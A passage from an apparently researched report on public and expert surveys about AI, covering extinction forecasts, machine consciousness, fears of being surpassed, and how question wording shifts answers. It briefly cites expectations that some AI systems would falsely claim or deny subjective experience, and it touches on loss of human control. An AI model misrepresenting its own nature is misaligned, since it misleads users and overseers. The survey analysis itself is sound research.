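These forecasters came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and three quarters of them gave extremely bad outcomes from HLMI more than a 10% chance. Their good record on mathematics shows that people with high estimates of catastrophe can judge near-term progress well, but not that they are right about catastrophe. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so a year of test scores couldn't show even which view of timing was right. Their largest proportional error was overestimating the public's concern by a factor of three.

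LEAP's panellists may have been too cautious again. In the April to May wave, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

Researchers who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics have not necessarily underestimated the risk of extinction. That risk depends on whether an AI system would have harmful goals, whether people could control it and how governments would react, as well as on when it arrives. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not direct evidence about goals, control or government reactions. Earlier arrival could raise the danger by leaving less time for safety research, but the researchers' answers show little sign of that connection. Between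 2022 and 2023, their forecast for HLMI moved thirteen years closer, while their median for extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5% and their mean fell from 14% to 9%.

The mathematics forecast is a reason to trust the extinction estimates less. Mathematics was close to these researchers' expertise and had a clear test of success, yet their combined forecast was still far too slow. They had less relevant knowledge about extinction and no past cases to learn from. The error doesn't show whether the true chance of extinction is above or below 5%.

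## Surveys on machine consciousness

There is no agreed way to check whether an AI system has subjective experience, so forecasts of machine consciousness, unlike forecasts that AI will prove a theorem, may never be tested against the outcome. Surveys on the subject are more useful as evidence of what people believe about conscious AI and what they would want done about it.

### Beliefs about present and future AI

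Dreksler and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults the same questions between 8 and 30 May 2024. The researchers had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal in 2022. Only 6.2% of those invited took part, but the invitation didn't mention consciousness, so it should not have attracted people with a special interest in the subject. The questionnaire defined subjective experience, and respondents could see the definition again by hovering over the phrase.

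About half of each group estimated the chance that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by three dates. Both halves estimated the chance that none ever would. These are the medians:

| | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Exists now (2024) | 1% | 5% |
| Exists by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Exists by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Will never exist | 10% | 25% |

The two groups gave fairly similar answers, but people within each group disagreed widely. For 2034, the middle half of the researchers' answers ran from 5% to 60%, and the public's from about 7% to 60%. The public's median was higher than the researchers' both for the chance that conscious AI already exists and for the chance that it never will. A quarter of the public put the chance of "never" at 70% or more.

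The other half of the respondents named the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Both groups gave a median of 2050 for a 50% chance. They could not answer "never", which may have made these dates too early.

The Sentience Institute, a non-profit that wants people to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings, asks more directly whether any existing AI is sentient. It has run its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey in five separate years since 2021, most recently with 1,344 US adults in November 2026. The institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports that 17% of them thought some current AI was sentient. That is close to the figures for 2021 (18%) and 2023 (about 20%).

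That is surprising, because AI changed enormously over those five years. If people judged AI by its behavior, more of them should now think it sentient. They may instead be answering from a settled view of what machines are, or they may raise their standard for sentience as machines improve.

AIMS respondents have also given much earlier dates than respondents to the survey by Dreksler and colleagues. In 2023 the median AIMS forecast was that AI would be sentient in five years. Part of the difference probably comes from the AIMS question, which asked people to guess how many years from now AI "will be sentient" and so assumed that it would be. The forecast is therefore weak evidence of how confident people are that AI will ever be sentient. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that only 35% of the main AIMS sample in 2024 thought sentient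 AI was possible, while 25% thought it wasn't and 40% were unsure.

### Expert forecasts of digital minds

Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people for *Futures with Digital Minds* in February and March 2025. Most were specialists in digital minds, AI experts, philosophers, other academics or professional forecasters. The survey defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, including simulated brains as well as AI models. Participants were told to count only minds with at least a roughly human capacity for wellbeing.

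The median participant gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that one will ever exist. The median estimate of the chance that one would exist was 4.5% by 2025, 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by mid-century and 65% by 2100. The 2100 estimate falls between those of the two groups surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues, although the definitions differ.

Caviola and Saad recruited partly through groups that study digital minds, and they warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider the subject important. This could matter considerably because forecasts for 2040 varied widely between groups. The median was about 50% among digital-minds specialists and AI experts, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among professional forecasters. Only seven forecasters took part, but superforecasters were similarly more sceptical than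 AI experts about extinction.

By far the most common obstacle participants mentioned in their written comments was that a catastrophe, such as human extinction or loss of control over AI, might happen before anyone created a digital mind. A low forecast can therefore come from someone who expects AI to kill everyone first, as well as from someone who finds conscious machines implausible.

Most participants expected AGI to arrive before digital minds, and the median chance they gave of digital minds coming first was 27.5%. The survey defined AGI as AI that matches or outperforms humans at almost all economically valuable tasks. Caviola and Saad suggest that participants may have expected this order more because they were confident that AGI is close than because they believed consciousness has to come later. One participant argued that people had expected the opposite order before large language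 models appeared, and that they may keep raising the standard for consciousness as AI improves. If the public is doing the same, that would explain why the AIMS figure has stayed steady.

### Whether using AI makes it seem conscious

Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, surveyed 300 US residents about ChatGPT. Most attributed at least some possibility of experience to it, and frequent users attributed more. This is compatible with the 17% in AIMS, because someone who thinks there is a small chance that ChatGPT feels something would count towards Colombatto and Fleming's majority but would probably answer "no" or "not sure" when asked whether any AI is sentient.

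The Sentience Institute found that more people saw AI as having emotions and feelings in 2023 than in 2021. By 2026, this had fallen back to the 2021 level, although far more people were using AI. The belief should have spread with use if talking to a chatbot persuades people that it has a mind, as the link between using AI and believing it has a mind suggests.

A comparison within a single year also counts against the idea. In late 2024, Pauketat and colleagues gave the AIMS questionnaire to its usual sample from commercial survey panels and to a second sample from Prolific, the website Dreksler and colleagues used to recruit their public sample. In the Prolific sample, 64% had had a conversation with an AI, compared with 29% in the usual sample. Yet only 11% of the Prolific sample thought that sentient AI already existed, compared with 17% of the usual sample.

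The two samples also differed in education, income and politics, so use may not explain the gap in belief. Still, the AIMS results make it less likely that use is the main reason frequent users see more of a mind in ChatGPT. People who already feel that a chatbot has a mind may enjoy talking to it more.

### Three different worries

People who worry about machine consciousness may fear that conscious machines would harm people, that people would harm the machines, or that people would be misled into thinking a machine has a mind when it doesn't. These fears can lead to opposite policies. Someone who fears for the machines may want laws to protect them, while someone who thinks they only imitate feelings may consider such laws a mistake.

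| Survey | Harm to people | Harm to machines | People being misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreksler and colleagues | Would subjective experience make AI more dangerous? | Should society protect its welfare, and what rights should it have? | Could people tell whether an AI had experience? |
| AIMS | Will AI harm me, other Americans or future people? | Does sentient AI deserve respect, welfare standards or legal rights? | Is any current AI sentient? |
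| Caviola and Saad | Only through possible conflicts with AI safety | Would digital minds' lives be good or bad? | How many AI systems would make false claims about their experience? |

The last column mostly covers beliefs and forecasts, not worry. Colombatto and Fleming's study also belongs there because it measured how much experience people attribute to ChatGPT, not whether they thought this was a problem.

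### Danger to people

In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 59% of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, and 14% disagreed. Among AI researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. Many people in both groups therefore either reject VanRullen's argument that consciousness by itself adds nothing to the danger or haven't considered it.

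One possible reason is that people think a machine needs subjective experience to be very capable. Dreksler and colleagues asked which tasks an AI could do as well as a skilled human only if it had subjective experience. Among the public, 68% said this of working as a therapist and 61% of acting as a fair judge, compared with 43% and 33% of the researchers. People who think this way would expect a conscious machine to be more capable and therefore able to do more damage. The public linked experience to ability more often than the researchers did and also saw more danger in machine experience, but the published percentages don't show whether the same people held both views.

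People were less sure whether conscious AI would be able to behave more morally towards humanity. Among the public, 38% agreed that it would and 24% disagreed, while among researchers 31% agreed and 34% disagreed. Someone could consistently expect conscious AI to be both more dangerous and more capable of moral behaviour, since most people would say the same about humans compared with simple machines.

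Gault (2026) reports in *Americans Don't Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It*, an article for the news site 404 Media, that more than 82% of AIMS respondents in 2026 thought sentient machines would be harmful to humans, up from 69% in 2021. The Sentience Institute's summary describes the increase as growing worry that AI will harm respondents themselves, people in the United States and future people. It doesn't limit this to sentient AI, so the 82% may include a lot of worry about ordinary AI.

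Jacy Reese Anthis, one of the researchers behind AIMS, gave Gault an explanation that also involves ordinary AI. He said that "slop" (low-quality AI content), data centres and job losses had shaped people's views, and that the reaction had been worse than people in the industry expected. If he is right, near-term harms are making people more hostile to conscious machines, which few of them think exist yet.

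Gault's article also describes AGI as "sentient machines". A respondent who equates the two would answer a question about sentient AI with an opinion on highly capable AI. The AIMS questionnaire defined sentience on the relevant questions in at least one of its surveys, but respondents may still have relied on what they already associated with the word.

### Harm to the machines

Dreksler and colleagues asked whether society should protect the welfare of six groups for their own sake. They defined welfare as a group's rights, interests or wellbeing.

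| Protect the welfare of... | US adults who agree | AI researchers who agree |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96% | 98% |
| Animals | 91% | 91% |
| The environment | 91% | 90% |
| Businesses and organisations | 49% | 47% |
| AI with subjective experience | 43% | 46% |
| AI without subjective experience | 22% | 12% |

Support for protecting a conscious AI is about as high as support for protecting a company and about half as high as support for protecting animals. Subjective experience raised support for protecting AI by 34 percentage points among the researchers and 21 points among the public. The increase was smaller among the public partly because more of them were willing to protect AI that feels nothing.

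When respondents imagined that they were confident an AI had subjective experience, they were much readier to give it duties than rights:

| Such an AI should... | US adults who agree | AI researchers who agree |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all other beings well | 85% | 81% |
| Be accountable for its actions | 77% | 74% |
| Receive care and protection, like a pet | 55% | 48% |
| Have legal protection from harm and mistreatment | 48% | 57% |
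| Have some civil and political rights | 36% | 29% |
| Be free to act outside others' control | 33% | 29% |

Since 77% of the public supported holding a conscious AI accountable and 48% opposed giving it civil and political rights, at least a quarter must have held both views. People treat children similarly, giving them some duties but not the vote. But respondents could also have supported accountability to keep people safe, without thinking of the AI as a member of society.

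Respondents also said how confident they would have to be that an AI had subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration. The median answer was 67% for the public and 65% for the researchers. Most respondents would wait for considerably stronger evidence than some philosophers and scientists, who think a realistic possibility of experience is enough reason to take precautions.

Caviola and Saad's participants were more inclined to see this as urgent. For some questions, they had to assume that the first digital mind would be an AI model created by 2040. On that assumption, the median participant expected that within five years digital minds would have as much total capacity for wellbeing as a billion humans. Participants disagreed on whether these minds' lives would be good or bad overall, though the answers leaned slightly towards good. Optimists thought developers might design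 the minds to be happy, while pessimists mentioned neglect, mistreatment and suffering during training.

They broadly expected the public to underestimate how much wellbeing or suffering digital minds could experience. They also thought that, within a decade of the first digital mind, there might be moderate public support for basic protection from harm, but that support for full civil rights would remain limited. American opinion in 2024 was already much the same.

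### More fear and less sympathy

Fear of AI has grown and concern for its welfare has shrunk since 2021, according to the AIMS survey. The table combines figures from Gault, from Pauketat and colleagues, and from the Sentience Institute, including its 2021 baseline.

| Share of Americans who agree | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will harm people | 69% | 82% |
| There should be a global ban on developing sentient AI | 58% | 69% |
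| Sentient AI would deserve respect | 75% | 64% |
| There should be welfare standards for sentient AI | 59% | 51% |
| Sentient AI belongs in the "moral circle" | 48% | 37% |

Support for legal rights also fell, from 38% in 2023 to 31% in 2026, when 85% of respondents wanted AI to be subservient to humans. The Sentience Institute wants people to care more about artificial minds, so it had no obvious reason to bias the results in this direction.

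A single measure of "concern about machine consciousness" would have hidden this change. If half the questions had been about danger to people and half about the welfare of machines, the rise in one concern could have cancelled out the fall in the other, leaving the average unchanged.

Dreksler and colleagues say their own data can't settle whether people want to ban conscious AI to protect humans or to prevent machines from suffering. In the trends, support for a ban rose while fear of AI rose and sympathy for it fell, so the increase probably comes mainly from fear for humans. This evidence is indirect, because each wave surveyed different people and the published figures don't show whether those who became more afraid were the ones who began to support a ban.

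People can support a ban on sentient AI without being hostile to AI. In 2026, among respondents with an opinion on each question, 69% supported a ban and 64% thought sentient AI would deserve respect. Unless a very large number had no opinion, many respondents must have agreed with both. Some of them may want to prevent sentient AI because they would feel obliged to treat it well.

### Why support for a ban differs so much

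In late 2024, 66% of Americans in the main AIMS survey supported a ban on developing sentient AI. Six months earlier, Dreksler and colleagues found that 31% of the public thought governments should ban AI with subjective experience, and 41% thought developers should never build it. Most of this difference comes from how the surveys recruited people, counted answers and worded the statements.

Pauketat and colleagues tested the effect of recruitment by putting the same AIMS questions to their usual sample, where 66% supported a ban, and to people on Prolific, where 57% did. The Prolific respondents were more educated, more liberal and more familiar with AI, and generally saw less risk in it. But the measured characteristics explained less than a tenth of the gap in caution about sentient AI, so pollsters could not remove the gap just by weighting the Prolific answers.

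The 66% figure may be more accurate because the usual AIMS sample resembles the population in more ways. But it isn't a random sample either, since people also choose to join commercial survey panels.

The surveys also count people differently. AIMS percentages leave out those who chose "no opinion", while Dreksler and colleagues included respondents who neither agreed nor disagreed and those who said they didn't know. Leaving out both of these groups gives a fairer comparison:

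| Statement | Sample | Agree, among everyone | Agree, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Global ban" on developing sentience (AIMS) | Commercial panels | not given | 66% |
| "Global ban" on developing sentience (AIMS) | Prolific | not given | 57% |
| Developers should never build it (Dreksler and colleagues) | Prolific | 41% | 57% |
| Governments should ban it (Dreksler and colleagues) | Prolific | 31% | 43% |

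Differences in recruitment account for about 9 of the 35 percentage points between the 66% and 31% results, and differences in counting account for about 12. The remaining 14 or so could come from wording, changes in opinion over six months, or chance.

Wording is the most likely of these explanations, because the statement about developers got 57% agreement on the same website and with the same way of counting, which matches the AIMS result for a global ban. Fewer people agreed when the statement made governments responsible. The AIMS statement doesn't say who would impose the ban, so people who distrust the government may still agree with it. The choice between "sentience" and "subjective experience" seems to matter less, although two differences in wording may have cancelled out.

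The surrounding questions may also affect how people respond to a statement. The Sentience Institute's results for 2023 include 69% support for a ban on sentient AI, but the main AIMS survey that year found only 62%. The higher figure appears to come from an additional survey, which the Sentience Institute framed around risks and safety, whereas it gave the main survey a clear moral framing. People who have just answered questions about the dangers of AI may be readier to ban it. In the main survey, support rose in every wave with a published figure, from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023, then 66%, and finally 69% in 2026, so the matching 69% figures from 2023 and 2026 shouldn't be read as a sign that opinion stood still.

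AI researchers are much less supportive of a ban than the public, and the way responses are counted can't explain the difference. Only 15% of the researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues thought governments should ban AI with subjective experience, and excluding those who didn't take a side raises this only to 18%. About 41% of researchers agreed that developers should actively try to build such systems, compared with 27% of the public.

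Caviola and Saad's participants had mixed views on a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040, leaning slightly in favour. Supporters thought it would give people time to prepare and might indirectly help with AI safety. Opponents argued that it could delay safety measures and that digital minds might then arrive when more was at stake.

The participants also disagreed about whether protecting people from AI and protecting AI from people would conflict. Monitoring or shutting down a system might harm a digital mind, while protecting its welfare could make it harder to control. But tools that show what is happening inside a model could help with both aims, and a system that shares human goals would need less coercion.

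### People misled about AI minds

People could be misled about machine consciousness even if no machine ever becomes conscious. In 2022 a Google engineer claimed that a language model had developed subjective experience, and some critics thought the claim was premature or a distraction from more pressing risks. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) argues that public perception will be very important even if experts agree that existing systems are unlikely to be conscious. It also calls public perception a more tractable problem than consciousness itself, since researchers can study what leads people to see a mind in a chatbot and use the results to design systems that don't exploit vulnerable users' emotions.

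People could also make the opposite mistake of dismissing experiences that an AI did have, and might then mistreat it without knowing. Dreksler and colleagues describe both errors as risks, and cite Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, who called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous".

In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the median respondent in both groups gave a 60% chance that people could tell if an AI had subjective experience. The question didn't cover the chance that people would see experience in a machine that has none, which worries many critics of chatbots.

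Respondents also rated how important various kinds of evidence and expertise would be in deciding whether an AI had subjective experience. About 48% of the public rated what the AI says about itself as very or extremely important, compared with 34% of the researchers. Developers can easily train a model to claim or deny that it has feelings, so people who rely on this evidence could be misled. Both groups gave more weight to technical AI experts and to scientists who study the brain and mind, which should offer some protection if people listen to them.

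Caviola and Saad's participants expected only a minority of AI systems without subjective experience to claim falsely and systematically that they had it, and only a minority of digital minds to falsely deny having it. But Caviola and Saad point out that even a small percentage could mean a very large number of systems if companies run enough of them.

None of these surveys asked people directly how worried they are about being misled in this way. The closest result is from Eom and colleagues, who found that 64.4% of respondents thought AI would make it too hard to tell the human from the non-human, though respondents may also have been thinking of things like fake photographs.

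### Consciousness beside other concerns

A survey about consciousness can overstate how much people care about the subject. Members of the public typically spent 18 minutes on the questionnaire by Dreksler and colleagues, and afterwards most wanted safeguards against the risks. The researchers acknowledge that these answers may not show how people weigh the issue against others.

Machine consciousness usually ranks very low when surveys compare it with other harms. Probably fewer than 2% of the London researchers named conscious machines as their main worry, and AI welfare was outside the top five when experts chose their three greatest concerns from 24 risks. But those experts were choosing among harms up to 2030, and most people surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues and by Caviola and Saad thought conscious AI was unlikely to exist by then.

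In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, 69% of Americans supported a ban on sentient AI and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. This is one of the few direct comparisons of the two concerns, and it suggests that Americans are at least as willing to ban sentient AI as AI smarter than humans.

People could be more willing to ban sentient AI than smarter-than-human AI even if they consider superintelligence the greater danger. A ban on smarter-than-human AI would have obvious drawbacks, such as missed medical discoveries, whereas most people have little use for a machine that feels pain. The 59% who think subjective experience makes AI more dangerous may also see a ban on sentient AI as a way to prevent powerful, uncontrollable AI, in which case the questions about the two bans partly measure the same fear.

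## Surveys on being surpassed or replaced by machines

Fear of losing human primacy covers several possibilities: machines becoming more intelligent than people, machines making the decisions, and people losing abilities or no longer feeling special. A machine could become more intelligent than people without being conscious, killing anybody or taking anybody's job. A retired judge, for example, has no job to lose and may not expect AI to end the world, but might still hate the idea of a machine deciding court cases, or feel that a lifetime's skill counts for less once a program has it too. Few people raise the subject in these terms unprompted (only 1.0% of the London researchers' answers were about disempowerment), so most of the evidence comes from questions that suggest it to them.

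### Machines becoming more intelligent than people

YouGov has asked Americans about robot intelligence twice a year since January 2021. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) calls this tracker one of the few sources for studying AI attitudes over time. Respondents choose whether they most agree that most robots are already more intelligent than humans, that robots will be able to become so, or that they never will, or they answer "none of these" or "don't know". According to Our World in Data's *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future* (2026), the eleven waves up to December 2025 each had between 1,001 and 1,085 respondents, so a change of two or three points between waves could easily be chance.

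The tracker probably misses some people who believe that machines have already surpassed human intelligence, because its first statement refers to "most robots". Someone who thinks that the best chatbots are more intelligent than people, but that robot vacuum cleaners aren't, can't truthfully choose that statement.

YouGov also runs the tracker in Britain. In October 2023, according to TruePublica's *How intelligent do Brits think robots are* (2023), 50% said robots would be able to develop higher intelligence, 19% said they would not and 18% didn't know. In another British YouGov survey, 21% thought robots had already overtaken humans, 38% thought they would in time and 20% doubted they ever would. Sceptics made up about a fifth of the public in both surveys, and a similar share in the US survey for YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*,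 where 23% thought it unlikely that any technology would become more intelligent than people.

Some of these beliefs are not very firm. In that US survey, from February and March 2026, 65% said that a technology was already more intelligent than people or was likely to become so. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) reports that four months earlier, 61% of 1,770 Americans surveyed by YouGov thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. Unless opinion changed a great deal over the winter, at least a quarter of Americans would have agreed with both statements. The tracker avoids this problem by making people choose between the two views.

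There is some evidence that Americans rate machines' abilities more highly than they used to. YouGov found that the share who consider computers smarter than humans has doubled since 2022. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found a smaller change when it asked about particular tasks. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who said AI performs worse than people fell by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Most of the shift was to "about as well as people", and the share who thought AI was better hardly changed. On every task that Gallup asked about in both years, more people still rated AI worse than better.

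Americans are divided over whether AI is already better at thinking than the average person. In a July 2026 poll for YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*, 33% said it was better, 29% said it was worse and 25% said the two were about the same. Respondents also compared AI with 14 individuals, including themselves. More people rated AI above themselves than below. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson was the only individual more people rated above AI than below it, by four points.

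Respondents also rated AI more favorably on factual knowledge than on creativity. For questions that require factual knowledge, 44% said AI was better than humans and 18% said it was worse. For questions that require creativity, 25% said it was better and 37% said it was worse.

For YouGov's *AI* (2026), 1,099 US adults compared AI with professionals at 22 tasks, each rating a random 15. They did this for AI in spring 2026 and again for AI a decade later. These are six of the tasks:

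| Task | AI better now | AI better in a decade | AI worse in a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% | 20% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% | 23% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% | 34% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% | 41% |
| Judging court cases | 10% | 13% | 52% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 10% | 13% | 56% |

Respondents who rated AI better than a professional outnumbered those who rated it worse at only four of the 22 tasks now, and at five in a decade. The share who thought AI would be better rose most for medical diagnosis, by nine points. These results seem to conflict with the 65% who said that a technology already is, or probably will "eventually" become, more intelligent than people. But "eventually" could mean much later than a decade, and a professional is a higher standard than an ordinary person. Some respondents may also have rushed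 through the roughly 30 ratings and repeated their first answers.

None of these questions measures whether people would mind being surpassed. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, 63% of respondents supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI. They came closer to expressing a worry, but they may have feared what such a machine would do rather than its greater intelligence.

### Machines making the decisions

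In AP-NORC's September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults, about 8 in 10 said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans rated this about equally important, although 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly.

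That makes human control a widely shared goal, but AP-NORC didn't ask how worried people were about losing it, and few people seem likely to call it unimportant. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what "human control" meant. It could mean that a doctor checks a diagnosis or that somebody can switch off a superintelligence. The 64% who said AI was developing too fast are even weaker evidence of that worry, because they may have been thinking of jobs or electricity bills.

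Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota quoted by Fortune, said his main concern was job loss, including his own, and described driverless trucks running up and down the motorway day and night. He then brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots set out to kill everybody, and said there was nothing he could do to control AI. A pollster who asked for his single greatest concern would have recorded his worry about jobs but not his worries about human control and extinction.

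Asking about a machine that outperforms people is a better test of whether they value control for its own sake. In a Quinnipiac University (2026) poll, 81% said they would prefer to rely on both AI and a human to read medical scans, even if AI were proven to be more accurate than a human. Another 14% would prefer a human alone and 3% AI alone. So 95% wanted a human involved, which Brian O'Neill of Quinnipiac sees as a lack of trust in AI. But someone who trusts the machine could also sensibly choose both to catch more mistakes. The 14% are clearer evidence of attachment to human judgement, because they rejected the more accurate reader altogether.

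People are especially reluctant to leave moral questions to AI. In the spring survey, YouGov found that 23% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, while 64% had little or no trust in it. Trust in AI to provide accurate information was much more evenly split, at 47% to 45%. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) describes roughly this attitude in its title. People can hold it without believing in superintelligence, since they can want a human judge in court either because they think AI is too stupid to judge a case or because they think it is dangerously clever.

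### People losing abilities or a sense of being special

In July 2025 Elon University asked 1,005 US adults how AI would affect twelve human capacities over the next ten years. More people expected a negative effect than a positive one on all twelve. Elon University's *Poll* highlights six of them:

| Capacity | More negative | More positive |
|---|---|---|
| Social and emotional intelligence | 55% | 9% |
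| Willingness and capacity to think deeply | 53% | 14% |
| Empathy and moral judgement | 49% | 8% |
| Sense of individual agency | 49% | 11% |
| Confidence in one's own abilities | 43% | 17% |
| Identity, meaning and purpose | 42% | 9% |

The first three rows are about people getting worse at things, which could happen even if machines never caught up with them. The last three are closer to a loss of primacy, since a person could keep every skill and still feel less confident or useful next to a better machine. Fewer people expected harm in these rows. On identity, meaning and purpose, 42% expected harm, while 49% chose neither the negative nor the positive answer.

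Lee Rainie, who directs the Elon initiative behind the poll, said the population "fears" that AI could diminish many of the qualities that make people uniquely human. That somewhat overstates the results, because respondents predicted effects and did not say how much those effects frightened them. When Elon asked about AI's overall effect on "the essence of being human", 41% expected roughly equal changes for better and worse, 25% expected mostly worse and 9% mostly better. Many of those who expected particular capacities to suffer must therefore have thought other changes would compensate, or have been unwilling to call the overall effect negative.

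Pew Research Center found that 50% of Americans expected AI to worsen people's ability to form meaningful relationships, while 5% expected it to improve that ability. For creative thinking, 53% expected AI to make it worse and 16% expected it to make it better, according to New Space Economy (2025). Younger adults were more pessimistic about creative thinking, with 61% of those under 30 expecting it to get worse, compared with 42% of those aged 65 and over.

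In the wave that produced its 2026 AGI forecasts, the LEAP panel also asked its members whether AI would make people better or worse at similar things over the next 20 years. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these results:

| AI will make people... | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |
| Better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
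| Better at making difficult decisions | 58.3% | not given | 36.9% |

At least 41% of the experts must have expected people to become both better at solving problems and worse at forming relationships. Experts can therefore be optimistic about AI's effect on human thinking and still share the public's pessimism about its effect on friendship and family life.

The gap on problem-solving may come partly from different readings of the question, which could refer to people's ability with or without an AI assistant. Someone with an assistant can solve problems they couldn't solve alone, but their unaided ability may get worse from lack of practice. An expert who pictured the person using the assistant would answer "better", while a member of the public who pictured the person without it would answer "worse".

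LEAP's public was also more optimistic about problem-solving than the Americans in Pew's survey, of whom 29% expected improvement and 38% expected decline. But LEAP's public was more pessimistic about relationships, so general optimism doesn't explain both differences. LEAP's respondents may have been more willing to take a side. In Pew's survey, 25% thought AI would make no difference to relationships, and about 20% gave no view.

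These are all predictions about people in general, so they can't show whether seeing a capable machine makes people feel less special or care more about traits that machines seem to lack. Testing this requires an experiment that compares people who have just read about such a machine with people who haven't.

### Compared with extinction and job loss

The best comparison comes from the detailed results of the February and March survey, YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), because respondents used the same scale for abilities, jobs and extinction:

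| Concern about technology | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on attention span | 40% | 70% |
| Effect on the job market | 30% | 62% |
| Effect on social relationships | 27% | 61% |
| Effect on creativity and the arts | 23% | 52% |
| Causing the end of the human race | 14% | 41% |

About as many respondents were concerned about social relationships as about the job market, and far fewer were concerned about extinction. These findings have the same limits as the rest of that survey, and much of the worry about attention may be due to phones.

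The comparison with job loss also depends on whose job is at stake. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years. But YouGov found that only 36% of employed people were very or somewhat concerned about losing their own job or having their hours or salary cut. Worry about what technology does to relationships is therefore more common than worry about one's own job, though the figures for these two worries come from different surveys and the 36% covers only employed people.

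When AP-NORC asked people to rate human control and job loss separately, the two came out about level. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, voters had to choose whether they worried more about AI disrupting the economy or falling out of human control, and they leaned towards the economy. The two results are compatible, since people can consider both issues extremely important and still put the economy slightly ahead.

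Losing control of AI is much harder to compare with extinction, because it is one of the main ways people imagine AI causing extinction. AP-NORC's list of goals did not include preventing extinction, and the AI Impacts survey combined extinction and permanent disempowerment in a single question.

There is no good survey comparison between people's worry about being outthought by machines and their worry about extinction. YouGov asked how concerned people were about extinction, but only how likely they thought it was that a technology would become more intelligent than people. To compare the two worries, a pollster would have to describe a harmless machine far more intelligent than any human and ask how much its intelligence alone would bother people.

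## How question wording changes the answers

Researchers can measure the effect of wording with a split-sample experiment, which randomly assigns respondents to different versions of a question. A large gap between the groups' answers almost certainly comes from the question rather than the respondents, and is called a framing effect. In surveys about AI and extinction, changing the question has moved forecasts by decades and one estimate by a factor of 750,000.

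### Tasks or occupations

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 researchers when machines would be able to do every task, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. They asked another 774 when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and the 50% date was 2116.

An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should also be able to do every job. The date for occupations should therefore be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier, but it was 69 years later. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also produced gaps of more than sixty years.

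Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities:

- Only the question about tasks told researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those answering about occupations may have allowed for wars or other disasters.
- Those answering about occupations had already given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off.
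- Researchers may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- They may have pictured employers actually replacing people, although the question told them to consider only whether it was feasible.

A later survey could test how thinking about particular jobs affects researchers' answers by asking some of them about full automation first. The jobs researchers named as the last to be automated were most often in computing and mathematics, which includes their own, so some may have been thinking about how hard they themselves would be to replace.

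The gap is much smaller at the early end of the forecasts. Researchers gave a 10% chance by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations, a difference of ten years. The averaged curves rise slowly in later decades, so a moderate difference in probability can become a very large difference in years.

### Years or probabilities

AI Impacts also varied the form of the answer, asking half of the researchers for a number of years and the other half for probabilities by set dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. The answers in years put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2040, while the answers in probabilities put it at 2057. AI Impacts gave the two halves equal weight to reach its published forecast of 2047.

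Many people probably don't have a settled forecast and work one out from the numbers in the question, so the wording can change their answer. Someone asked for the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years might answer 15%, 30% and 60%, which puts the 50% point about 40 years away. If asked instead when the chance reaches 50%, the same person might say 20 years because it is a round number. Grace and colleagues found the same effect in their earlier surveys and don't know which form of the question is more accurate.

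Forecasts of machine consciousness also depend on how the question is asked. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, some AI researchers gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of it, and their median was 2050. Others gave probabilities for particular years, and a straight line between their medians reaches 50% around 2070. Part of the gap may exist because only the second group could answer "never".

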